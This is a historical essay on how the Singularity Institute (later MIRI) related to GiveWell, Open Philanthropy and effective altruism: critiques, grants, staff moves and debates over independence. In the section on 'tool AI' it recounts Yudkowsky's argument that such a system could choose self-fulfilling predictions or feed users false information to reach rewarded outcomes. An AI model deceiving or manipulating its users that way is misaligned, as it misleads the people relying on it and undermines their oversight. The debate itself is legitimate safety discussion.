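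Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would let the Institute do substantially more. The staff replied that they had no immediate plans for more funding. They were thinking about better places to live and work. A project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they did not yet have the groundwork or the team. Karnofsky concluded that they were not asking GiveWell to recommend the Institute to new donors. The Institute was therefore partly responsible for GiveWell's silence in 2011.

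This answer is hard to reconcile with the Institute's fundraising. The Tallinn-Evans challenge had ended only weeks earlier, and the next drive opened in July. The staff did say they liked to have a small surplus for conferences and for hiring good people they might meet. In January 2012 Karnofsky told a reader of GiveWell's blog that the Institute's representatives had since implied they could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

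He agreed with the Institute that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, and that a Friendly AI, if someone could build it first, would be astronomically beneficial. But he had little confidence that the Institute had the right team. The famous people who should have been better judges than he was mostly ignored its arguments, and the people he knew who were best placed to judge shared his doubts. The Institute's staff pointed to Thiel and Tallinn, and mentioned that Google's general AI team had hired a friend of the community.

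Karnofsky wanted to see an achievement that many people had attempted and few had managed, such as a patent, a strong publication or a successful product. The staff were working on publications but were unsure about products, because an insight useful for building any general AI might help someone build an unfriendly one first. He suggested harmless applications such as speech recognition and translation, which could also earn money. The staff disagreed, and said they had few achievements partly because they had changed direction, for example by abandoning the programming language Flare. Their caution followed from their beliefs about AI, but it removed one of the few ways an outsider could have checked their ability.

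Some of the Institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that he did not need to be convinced about the team, because even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the project worthwhile. He rejected this argument as a Pascal's mugging. The Institute's staff rejected it too, saying that others might use it on their behalf but they did not.

### The exchange with Tallinn

Karnofsky's discussion with Tallinn began with a phone call on May 10, 2011. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. The discussion continued by email until June 24, and Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) agreed to publish it.

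Tallinn admitted that he knew little about the Institute's research. He thought its most important contribution by far was to have pointed out the problem. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared looking for a solution to looking for a cure for one's own terminal disease, which nobody would demand also have commercial uses. As a programmer, he could vouch that the Institute's people were very intelligent. He also thought they had enough money for what they were doing. This was a striking opinion from one of their largest donors, and it agreed with what the staff had said in February.

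He compared the task to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted that they understood the situation that well, since there might be no bomb, or the steps they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky imagined a bomb that nobody present knew anything about, with a bomb squad possibly on its way. He thought people in that position should work on other important problems.

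Most of the emails concern a design that Karnofsky called "Google Maps AGI". Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but it does not drive the car. He wrote out a program that would do the same for any goal:

1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome and find the action with the highest score.
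4. Show that action to the user, with its likely consequences.

Tallinn replied that a few more lines of code would make this dangerous. Someone could attach a simple program that repeatedly asked what data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, then sent that data. Competing groups would also feel pressure to let their systems improve themselves. Karnofsky agreed that such a machine would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, but thought a greedy or malicious owner would not use Friendliness research anyway.

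By the end, Tallinn thought he had found the main disagreement. As he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99 per cent sure that the first general AI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind. Tallinn put the chance of all three at less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent, largely because so many things had to be true at once. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought it more likely that narrower AI tools would make the Institute's work obsolete before general AI arrived. He also said that anyone can rewrite a prediction as a long list of conditions, and that he thought the Institute's scenario was the one with too many.

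Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed little about timing. Tallinn gave general AI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky found that reasonable. He attributed their differences more to philosophy and guesses about how people would use AI than to computer science. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the exchange, *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, praised Karnofsky's rigour. The commenter, evidently Luke Muehlhauser, was then helping the Institute, and wrote that organisations working on extinction risks had to run themselves better and argue more clearly if people wanted charity evaluators to rate them. Muehlhauser became the Institute's executive director that November.

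### The essay of May 2012 and the replies

Karnofsky (2012) published his full case, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)", on May 11. GiveWell had by then started GiveWell Labs, a project open to charities of any kind, so it could no longer exclude the Institute as out of scope. The decision not to recommend the Institute was GiveWell's, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments. He posted them only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see them there, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser designated three pieces, totalling just under 14,000 words, as official.

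Karnofsky objected first that even an AI designed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if the Institute had what it considered an airtight argument for its design and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. There could be a mistake in the proof, in the definition of safety or in the AI's picture of the world, and by the Institute's own reasoning a small mistake could be fatal. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

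Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a proof was meant to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrote itself, and that safety depended mostly on proving the right thing. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something. The question was fair, since Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure. Muehlhauser agreed that the task was very hard, but thought this counted against the Institute only if there was a safer alternative.

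Karnofsky had in mind the program he had described to Tallinn, which he now called a "tool", as opposed to an "agent", which carries out the best action itself. He thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and complained that the Institute had published almost nothing on the idea. He believed the Institute was making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging people to build Friendly agents.

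In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky disputed that tools would be safe and rejected the charge of neglect. He argued that no program could check every possible plan, so its suggestions would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted. People might have to trust suggestions they could not check, such as a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer. If designers rewarded accurate predictions, the program could choose ones that came true because people believed them, and if they rewarded good outcomes, it could give people false information that led to those outcomes. Designing a safe tool would therefore require much the same skills as designing a safe agent. On neglect, he listed well-known AI researchers who had each favoured a different solution, and observed that much software, from factory robots to high-frequency trading programs, already acted without human approval.

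Karnofsky responded with a more precise proposal based on AIXI, the researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best plan and print it. People would then question the program about the consequences and adjust it until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future sensory input, by methods that nobody could read, so its designers could not state a goal about the outside world. This was a strong objection to the example, but it did not refute Karnofsky's broader claim that developers would learn more from experiments than from theory worked out in advance.

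His third objection was that the Institute's work would probably turn out to be irrelevant. To him, it seemed to depend on a sudden jump to general AI, and he saw a chance of over 90 per cent that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming unimportant or meaningless. Muehlhauser replied that no sudden jump was necessary. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks but would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that few people were working on the problem. He said the Institute's experts would also study which research was likely to stay relevant. Karnofsky answered that the broader an organisation's mission was, the more impressive he needed its people to be, because a donor had less to check them against.

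Muehlhauser conceded much more on the Institute's record. Karnofsky criticised it for unclear arguments, few outside tests of its work, too little research on AI and an unsupported belief in its own superior rationality. He also blamed the 2009 theft on poor hiring or weak financial controls. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute had gone 11 years without basics covered in a beginner's guide to running nonprofits, such as a donor database and a strategic plan. He thought money had not been the main obstacle. When he telephoned the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before.

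In one respect, the Institute handled the theft better than the essay implied. A participant in the board's discussion wrote under Muehlhauser's reply that the board had expected to lose goodwill by reporting the theft but had reported it anyway, partly because it owed donors honesty. The Institute had no outside audit, though, and Muehlhauser said it would need more donations to pay for one.

Karnofsky was also unimpressed by the endorsements. He had seen no public statement in which Thiel or Ray Kurzweil agreed with the Institute's specific views, and suspected they supported it because of the Summit or a general interest in ambitious technology. This fits what Thiel told Reason in 2007. Karnofsky did not mention Tallinn in this passage, though Tallinn had endorsed the Institute clearly and in writing. Muehlhauser agreed that the Institute had few impressive endorsements and said it had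 not tried very hard to get them.

Supporters, apparently including some of the Institute's donors, were still telling Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He again called this a Pascal's mugging, and noted that Vassar and Yudkowsky also rejected the argument. Muehlhauser confirmed that the Institute instead argued that its chance of having a large effect was not tiny.

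Finally, Karnofsky advised donors not to give to the Institute. He said those determined to reduce existential risk could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants later, and wait for a better organisation. He thought the Institute should have some funding, but perhaps less than it had. Muehlhauser answered that its recent improvements had cost money and that a shortage of funds would stop them.

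This advice reflected a disagreement between Karnofsky and Muehlhauser about which charities to compare with the Institute. Karnofsky measured it against every charity that asked for donations. Muehlhauser was addressing people who already considered extinction the most important problem, and he thought that for them the Institute had to beat only the few other groups working on it. Karnofsky found the field promising but did not accept that it should outweigh everything else. The two organisations had different standards on this point, though both asked where a donation would do the most good.

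### Donors and readers after the essay

Gifts to the Institute rose by 51 per cent in 2012, with no visible harm from Karnofsky's advice. The yearly total does not separate the months before and after he gave it in May, and a few large gifts could hide the loss of many small ones. Still, the Institute could clearly pay for its work that year without GiveWell's recommendation, and with a GiveWell founder publicly advising against donations.

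Commenting on the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never been able to run the Institute himself, that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and that it survived until it could hire Muehlhauser only because funding was available "nonetheless". The donors who kept giving during this time were not applying GiveWell's standards. They probably cared more about the problem, or about Yudkowsky's ideas, than about management.

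GiveWell's refusal is much weaker evidence that the Institute stood outside effective altruism. GiveWell recommended very few charities, and nobody would say that a malaria charity had left the movement because it failed GiveWell's review. Karnofsky also treated the Institute's supporters as people who shared his purpose. He wrote that most of them cared more about the Institute's mission than about the Institute itself, an attitude he found "far too rare in the nonprofit world".

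The people who read his draft are better evidence of how close the two sides were. They included Muehlhauser himself, the Institute donor John Salvatier, Cari Tuna of Good Ventures, Amodei, Beckstead, and Jonah Sinick, joint winner of the efficient charity contest. Beckstead also helped Muehlhauser outline a paper making the case for work on AI risk.

LessWrong's readers did not treat Karnofsky as an outsider either. Their votes eventually gave his essay 329 points and Muehlhauser's reply 70. One reader called him the type of person the Institute "desperately needs to hire". Tallinn is hard to place on only one side, because the introduction to *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference, says he had been an effective altruist for many years.

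Karnofsky kept talking to the Institute after it became MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in October 2013 who was doing what. He later led Open Philanthropy when it made grants to MIRI.

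## How the two movements came to share money and people after 2012

Four years after Karnofsky advised donors not to give to the Singularity Institute, the grantmaker he led gave it $500,000 under its new name, MIRI. One grant does not show that the two movements merged. Movements can be said to have merged if they share funders, staff move between their organisations, they hold events together, and many of their members identify with both. These things can happen separately, since groups can share a funder when their members rarely meet, or have close friendships but separate funding.

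### Open Philanthropy's first grant

In 2011, GiveWell began working with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to the EA Forum, the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and began operating independently in 2017. It was therefore not yet fully separate from GiveWell when it made its first grant to MIRI in August 2016.

Open Philanthropy explained the grant at length because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to judge. The judgements came mainly from Karnofsky, Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead. Beckstead had argued with Karnofsky in 2010 about small chances of preventing extinction. MIRI sent them five recent results that it thought particularly good, all from "Agent Foundations", its mathematical research on how a reliable AI should reason. Most were about how such an AI should assign probabilities to mathematical statements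 that would take too long to prove. Four technical advisers reviewed the four written papers, two to each paper. One of them was Dario Amodei, who had joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight academics, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion. If that was right, the reviews were weak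 evidence of the work's quality, but they still gave Open Philanthropy no reason to fund much more of it. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite doubts about its research. The grant was partly a hedge, because few people were clearly qualified to assess the research, and it could be very valuable if the sceptics were wrong. The grant was also partly a reward. Advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having written in depth, as early as 2001, about the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI goals that match human values. MIRI had also given substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality, which Open Philanthropy was now funding too. MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of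 time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought it should pay them something for it.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that it considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community. Its reasons for the grant included MIRI's closeness to its own values, "particularly with respect to effective altruism". MIRI's staff read this account before publication and could have objected. Open Philanthropy doubted the research but trusted the people partly because it thought they shared its aims.

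### How the grants grew

MIRI (2016) announced Open Philanthropy's grant as its largest to date and its second-largest contribution from any single source. The largest contribution was probably a gift of $500,000 in cryptocurrency from the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, which Timelines dates to about January 2014. Open Philanthropy's grant equalled about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, then around $2 million.

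Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant in October 2017. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its account of the decision, gives as the main reason a very positive review of MIRI's paper on "logical induction", a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures that have not yet been proved. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with a high reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work, and its technical advisers were still sceptical on balance. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. It now aimed to pay for about half of MIRI's annual budget, whereas Thiel had probably supplied about a third of the Institute's gifts in 2010.

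From 2019, Open Philanthropy used a committee's votes instead of a single officer's judgment to decide how much to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the method. A small group of staff and trusted outside advisers read material from several grantees, and each member voted on how to divide a fixed budget among them. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. It had struggled to set the right amounts and to understand each organisation well enough to supervise it, given how much of the organisation's funding it was providing.

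The same committee set the size of grants to 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, including Open Philanthropy's later $7.5 million for the Centre. MIRI's main funder therefore treated it as one of the core organisations of the effective altruism community. The arrangement lasted until February 2022, when Open Philanthropy replaced the committee with two of its own teams.

Open Philanthropy made five grants to MIRI in all:

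| Year | Amount | Length | Main reasons or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | MIRI's early work on alignment, shared values, and the chance that the research was better than it looked |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | The review of logical induction, and less worry about over-endorsing MIRI |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Not stated | Stipends and guidance for people retraining to work on AI risk |
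| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Much the same case as before, with the amount set by the committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Much the same case as before, with the amount set by the committee |

The retraining grant was for programmers and other technically skilled people considering a career change, according to the description copied in Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The 2019 figure in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page for that year includes $540,000 that Open Philanthropy added in November. Most of the 2020 grant came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists their share as $6,243,750. Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, supplied the remaining $1.46 million through a partnership with Open Philanthropy.

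The grants total $14,756,250. Open Philanthropy alone thus gave the Institute almost six times its total income from 2009 to 2011, which was about $2.5 million. The grants were spread over a longer period, from August 2016 to about February 2022, but they still averaged nearly $2.7 million a year, almost three times the Institute's income in 2011.

MIRI had grown too, so the money covered less of its costs than these comparisons suggest. MIRI (2024) reported that its yearly spending between 2019 and 2023 peaked in 2020, at $7.7 million. The 2020 grant, spread evenly over its two years, would have covered half of that. The 2017 and 2019 grants were also still running for at least part of 2020, so Open Philanthropy probably covered more than half of MIRI's costs that year.

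### Money from other donors

Smaller sums came from Effective Altruism Funds, which pools donations and has appointed managers decide where they go. By July 2022 it had given MIRI over $670,000, according to the EA Forum. This is less than 5 per cent of what Open Philanthropy gave, but it came from donors who had chosen to give through an effective altruist fund. A leading rationalist also helped decide where effective altruists' donations went. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, was the main investigator for a $50,000 grant to MIRI in April 2019 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of Effective Altruism Funds.

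The EA Forum also credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund with nearly $900,000, but it is less clear which movement this money belongs to. The EA Forum's history describes the fund as one of several that support work on the long-term future from an effective altruist perspective. However, Timelines lists $883,000 given on the fund's recommendation in 2020, which is probably the whole amount, and $823,000 of that (93 per cent) came from Jaan Tallinn. He had been backing the Institute since 2010, long before the fund existed, so counting his money as new support from effective altruism would make the financial merger look larger than it was.

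MIRI also received very large gifts from cryptocurrency donors. In May 2021 it announced one worth about $15.6 million from an anonymous donor, slightly more than all five of Open Philanthropy's grants combined. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of it a year until 2024. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million at about the same time. It is impossible to say whether the anonymous donor was an effective altruist, a rationalist, both or neither. But Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, was never MIRI's only major source of money, and after 2021 MIRI could manage without its grants for several years.

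### Staff who moved

Luke Muehlhauser made the best-documented move between the two sides. In 2012, as the Institute's executive director, he wrote its official reply to Karnofsky's criticism. In May 2015 he announced that he was leaving MIRI to become a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where he would work under Karnofsky. Timelines credits his years in charge with improving MIRI's reputation with donors and its relations with the young effective altruism movement.

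Open Philanthropy made a grant to MIRI 15 months after Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, joined its staff. There is no sign that his new job won MIRI the money. Open Philanthropy named Beckstead as the main investigator and did not list Muehlhauser among the people whose opinions the decision reflected. It also gave MIRI only a third of the yearly sum it had considered. Still, having Muehlhauser on staff would have made it easier for Open Philanthropy to understand how MIRI worked.

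Amy Willey Labenz, who had uncovered the 2009 theft, also went on to work in effective altruism. She was executive producer of the Singularity Summits from 2010 to 2012, left at about the time the Institute sold the Summit, and later organised EA Global, the movement's main conference, in some years. Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its original form, and Timelines suggests that EA Global took on some of the Summit's character.

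Both of these people moved from the Institute to effective altruist organisations. Two moves are more significant here than they would be in a large industry, because the Institute had only four full-time employees in early 2011. MIRI's next director, Nate Soares, started in early June 2015 and was answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum by June 11.

### The first summits

Staff from both movements met at the first Effective Altruism Summit, a seven-day event in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013. Leverage Research, whose members had taken part in the 2011 vote on effective altruism's name, organised it. According to the EA Forum, the organisations that sent staff included GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, The Life You Can Save, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality.

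The keynote speakers were Singer, Thiel, Tallinn and Karnofsky. Thiel and Tallinn were among MIRI's largest donors, and Karnofsky had published the best-known criticism of it. The organisers evidently thought effective altruists should hear from MIRI's donors, even though Thiel stopped funding MIRI within about two years.

A 2014 conference in Oxford, Good Done Right, dealt with moral philosophy from an effective altruist perspective. Its eleven speakers included Ord, MacAskill, Beckstead and the philosopher Derek Parfit. None of the speakers worked for MIRI, though one of them, Nick Bostrom, was a research adviser to it. The two movements seem to have mixed more in California, where MIRI had its office, than among the philosophers in Oxford.

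### Members and their donations

The first survey of effective altruists, in 2014, drew 813 people who considered themselves part of the movement. Respondents could name more than one cause, and 71 per cent supported global poverty relief, while 54 per cent supported at least one of the causes closer to MIRI's, which were the far future, existential risk and AI risk. These figures add up to 125 per cent, so at least a quarter of respondents must have supported both, and many effective altruists evidently did not see the two as rivals.

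The survey's top three charities, led by the Against Malaria Foundation, all had high ratings from GiveWell. MIRI came fourth, even though GiveWell had declined to recommend it. Individual effective altruists were therefore giving to MIRI at least two years before Open Philanthropy did.

The survey is less informative about how many people identified with both movements. A person could support MIRI without reading LessWrong, or read LessWrong every day and give only to malaria charities. Respondents also chose to take part, so they were probably more committed than the average person who liked the movement's ideas.

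Later figures suggest that effective altruists moved towards the Institute's concerns. In the 2019 survey, 22 per cent said they had switched to the long-term future or existential risk as their main cause since joining the movement. By 2022 these causes received 34.3 per cent of effective altruist funding. Members may have changed their minds because of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* or progress in AI, rather than because they had joined the rationalist community.

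MIRI sought donations directly from effective altruists. In a 2016 appeal on the EA Forum, it explained why it thought its work was useful "from an EA perspective" and invited questions. An organisation wholly within effective altruism would hardly need to specify that perspective. But MIRI expected its arguments to persuade these readers, and some of its regular donors were clearly following the movement's advice. When its 2019 fundraiser brought in only $601,120, down from $2.5 million two years earlier, MIRI considered whether cryptocurrency prices had fallen too far for some donors to give as much, and whether others who had been earning to give had taken jobs working on the problems directly.

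### Good Ventures steps back

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller causes, which it did not name. They made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants. It said it had spread itself too thin and wanted to support fewer causes, ones its leaders believed in more strongly. Good Ventures made the decision, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, and apologised to the organisations affected.

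Moskovitz was much more specific in the comments under *An update from Good Ventures*, the EA Forum post where Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had shared the news. Moskovitz wrote of the rationalists, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it seemed likely to do good overall. He objected particularly to "decoupling", the habit of judging an idea separately from its holder's other views. He thought it let people with extreme views into the community so long as they were right about one unpopular thing, and he did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed.

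Rationalists were not the only people affected, as commenters said that Good Ventures was also leaving work on wild animals, invertebrates and the moral status of digital minds. Moskovitz complained that readers kept reducing his reasons to public relations, when he was also short of time, energy and political influence. Habryka has nevertheless continued to stress reputation. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) introduces a podcast in which Habryka mainly argued that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz had agreed that some of the work he was dropping harmed the movement's image, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

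Habryka had a direct interest in the dispute because his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, could apparently no longer get grants from Open Philanthropy, even for work related to AI safety. He called the new policy a blacklist of "methods, associations or conclusions" and thought funders should judge such work by its effect on AI risk. He also argued that the strange-sounding work of groups such as LessWrong and MIRI had first attracted Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb to important causes. He expected fewer talented people and donors to join without it.

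Moskovitz doubted that these donors had depended on Open Philanthropy's support for such groups. Tallinn's case partly supports both him and Habryka. The Institute's ideas did win Tallinn over, as Habryka's argument requires, but by 2010, several years before Open Philanthropy gave MIRI anything. His example suggests that rationalist work can attract money from outside effective altruism without a grant from Good Ventures.

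Other effective altruists worried about what the movement would lose if it kept its distance from the rationalists. They argued that it had learned many of its habits of reasoning from rationalists and would then have to teach those habits itself. Critics answered that careful reasoning is much older than LessWrong and that effective altruists could practise it without belonging to the rationalist community.

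Moskovitz thought separation could benefit both sides. He recommended that the rationalists find funders who sincerely shared their approach, and believed they would end up with a stronger community that "does not need to be inextricably linked" to effective altruism. Habryka also wanted more independent funders, and complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him when he tried to build ways to attract them.

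MIRI lost no current grant as a result. The last of Open Philanthropy's five grants was made in 2020 and was meant to cover two years. MIRI had since received the cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 and scaled back its alignment research, so it needed less money. It ended 2024 with about $16 million in reserve. By then it had concluded that technical research was moving too slowly to prevent disaster, and it was instead urging the public and governments to stop developing more advanced AI. It did not know how many of its earlier funders would support that.

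MIRI tested this in December 2025 with its first fundraiser in six years, and its money over the following months came from both old and new sources (MIRI 2025). *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI 2026) reported $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million, which was 61 per cent of the total of about $16.3 million. The roughly fifty people who gave about $5,000 or more included Edwin Evans, who had already given by 2004, and Richard Schwall, apparently the Rick Schwall who had backed the 2011 summer challenge.

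MIRI did not report why Moskovitz made the gift, which seems surprising given what he had written about the rationalists. But in 2024 he had also written that AI safety deserved more of his attention, and he may see a campaign against dangerous AI as separate from the community around LessWrong. If so, he had stopped funding the rationalists' meeting places and culture but was still funding some of the work that came out of them.

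The ties Good Ventures cut in 2024 were mainly with that community, and Lightcone was the clearest example. MIRI still seeks support from effective altruists. MIRI (2025) posted its December appeal on the EA Forum as well as LessWrong, and an employee answered readers there who asked exactly what it had produced.

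## Whether coming first shows independence

The argument that the rationalist lineage is independent of effective altruism because the Singularity Institute came first has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Institute and its donors existed before effective altruism did.
2. Whatever existed before a movement did not come from it.
3. Whatever did not come from a movement does not depend on it.
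4. So the rationalist lineage is independent of effective altruism.

Premise 1 is mostly true, premise 2 is true but proves less than it seems to, and premise 3 is false. The premises also concern only the Institute and its donors, while the conclusion concerns a whole lineage, much of which is younger than the Institute. The Center for Applied Rationality got its public name in 2012, and Lightcone Infrastructure started later. Even if the argument worked for the Institute, it would need separate support for these organizations.

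### The three premises

Premise 1 holds for the Atkinses' money and Thiel's first matching challenge, but it is doubtful for the 2010 and 2011 challenges. It is beyond dispute only if restricted to roughly the Institute's first eight years, and it then supports a conclusion only about those years.

Premise 2 relies on the fact that causes come before their effects. Nothing that happened in Oxford in 2009 could therefore have led Yudkowsky and the Atkinses to open a nonprofit in 2000. But organisations keep growing after they open, and later events can contribute to that growth. A movement that did not exist when the Institute first paid Yudkowsky could still be the reason MIRI was able to hire the researchers it did in 2018.

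Premise 2 is also compatible with a close relationship. A parent is older than her child and did not come from the child, but the two are closely related. If effective altruism descended partly from the people around the Institute, the Institute would have to be older.

A rough calculation shows how little the dates help to establish independence. Suppose three possibilities start out equally likely: the Institute's circle is an ancestor of effective altruism, a descendant of it, or unrelated to it. An ancestor must be older, and a descendant must be younger. If the two are unrelated, suppose there is an even chance that the Institute is older. Learning that it is older rules out "descendant" and raises the chance of "ancestor" from one-third to two-thirds, while the chance of "unrelated" stays at one-third.

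The even chance is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that both drew on a common source. But whatever chance one assumes, the Institute being older is never evidence for "unrelated" over "ancestor", because an ancestor is always older.

Premise 3 is mistaken because an organization can come to depend on something that began after it did. A machine-tool firm that opened in 1950 may sell most of its output to a carmaker founded in 1990, and would go bankrupt if the carmaker stopped buying. MIRI was in a similar but milder position after 2017, when Open Philanthropy began aiming to fund about half of its budget.

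The table applies each step of the argument to the four senses of independence.

| Sense | Did the Institute come first? | Does it follow that this part of it did not come from effective altruism? | Does it follow that it does not depend on effective altruism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Yes, by several years | Yes | Yes, because nothing later can undo a founding |
| Money | Yes, for gifts before about 2009 | Yes, for those gifts | No, because a later donor can become essential |
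| Ideas | Yes, for the appeals of 2002 | Yes, though both may share a source | No, because later contact can change an organisation's reasons |
| People and organisations | Yes, for the founders and early staff | Yes, for them but not for later recruits | No, because staff, donors and events can mix later |

The argument therefore shows only that the institute originated independently of effective altruism, which even the movement's harshest critics would accept.

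### What rationalists mean by coming first

Rationalists who bring up the dates are mostly asking for credit. Aspden (2021), a rationalist blogger, wrote a short history of the movement because some people now called themselves rationalists without remembering where the movement came from, and because critics confused it with philosophical rationalism, the much older rival of empiricism. He thought effective altruism had probably come out of the same community: "Bit of a coincidence if it wasn't us". He added that Giving What We Can had begun with a focus on poverty.

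Aspden claims that effective altruism descends from the rationalists, which is nearly the opposite of claiming that the two are independent. His argument from coincidence has some force, because LessWrong and Giving What We Can opened in the same year and soon shared members. But a common source would also explain the similarity, Ord already had Singer's arguments to start from, and Aspden was writing from memory.

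In 2014, a commenter told MacAskill that his history was unfair to MIRI. The commenter was also asking for credit, most of which Yudkowsky turned down. Some effective altruists have given credit freely. In *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, the writer recalls that "before EA even had a name", LessWrong was one of the best places to discuss its ideas. The writer's first post there, in 2011, was about what people later called earning to give.

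This writer went to LessWrong meetups in Boston because it was fun to toss ideas around, but hosted effective altruism meetups to strengthen a movement that seemed to be saving lives. After having children, the writer kept up only with effective altruism. So a person could belong to both groups and still tell them apart. The writer also repeats a complaint that effective altruists took key ideas from people they now shun. Anyone who makes that complaint must believe the two movements share those ideas.

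The rationalists' strongest argument is that the Institute would have been almost the same up to 2009 without effective altruism, but that without the Institute and the blogs around it, effective altruism would have lacked some of its first members, much of its early thinking about AI, and the site that held the efficient charity contest.

This is a good case, and most of it is probably true. It shows that effective altruism depended on the rationalists more than they depended on it during those years. It does not apply after 2016, when large sums went from effective altruism to the rationalists. It also counts against independence in ideas, because two movements' ideas are not independent if one learned them from the other.

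Rationalists who say the movements are separate tend to argue from their character rather than from which came first. In debates on LessWrong, some have said that rationalists value honesty and integrity for their own sake, while effective altruists are readier to trade them for a measurable result. Others have replied that the early Institute planned to transform the world without consulting anybody, which doesn't suggest that rationalists were more restrained. One reader wondered in what sense Yudkowsky was not an effective altruist, since he had spent most of his life on whatever he thought would do the most good, and also asked why Muehlhauser and Shulman had moved to effective altruism so easily after years in rationalist culture. The best answer in that exchange was that the two cultures are very similar compared with almost any others.

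A thought experiment in the comments on the LessWrong post *Focusing on helping the worst-off instead of empowering the best* comes closer to showing a real difference between the groups. Readers asked what each would be doing in a world without AI. One suggestion was that people who were only rationalists would be working on ageing and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), while people who were only effective altruists would be working on global health and factory farming. This is speculation, and the rationalists might never have formed an organised community without AI. But the suggestion fits what some of the early donors did with the rest of their money. Thiel gave far more to anti-ageing research than to the Institute in those years, while the first members of Giving What We Can pledged their money to fight poverty.

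### Gleiberman and Crary on descent

Some critics of effective altruism conclude from the same dates that the movement grew out of the Institute's circle. In a public talk in April, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) objected that the usual history starts with Peter Singer and omits the movement's "roots in AI circles". Her main target is longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future should be a leading moral priority. She says that "longtermism comes before not after EA".

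Crary points out that Yudkowsky used the words "effective altruist" in 2007. By 2006, Ord was working with Bostrom, who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study the risks of AI. Ord was also active on LessWrong by 2009, the year he launched Giving What We Can. From this, Crary infers that Ord "would have been aware" of the rationalist route to effective altruism and of the hope that training in rationality would help people control AI.

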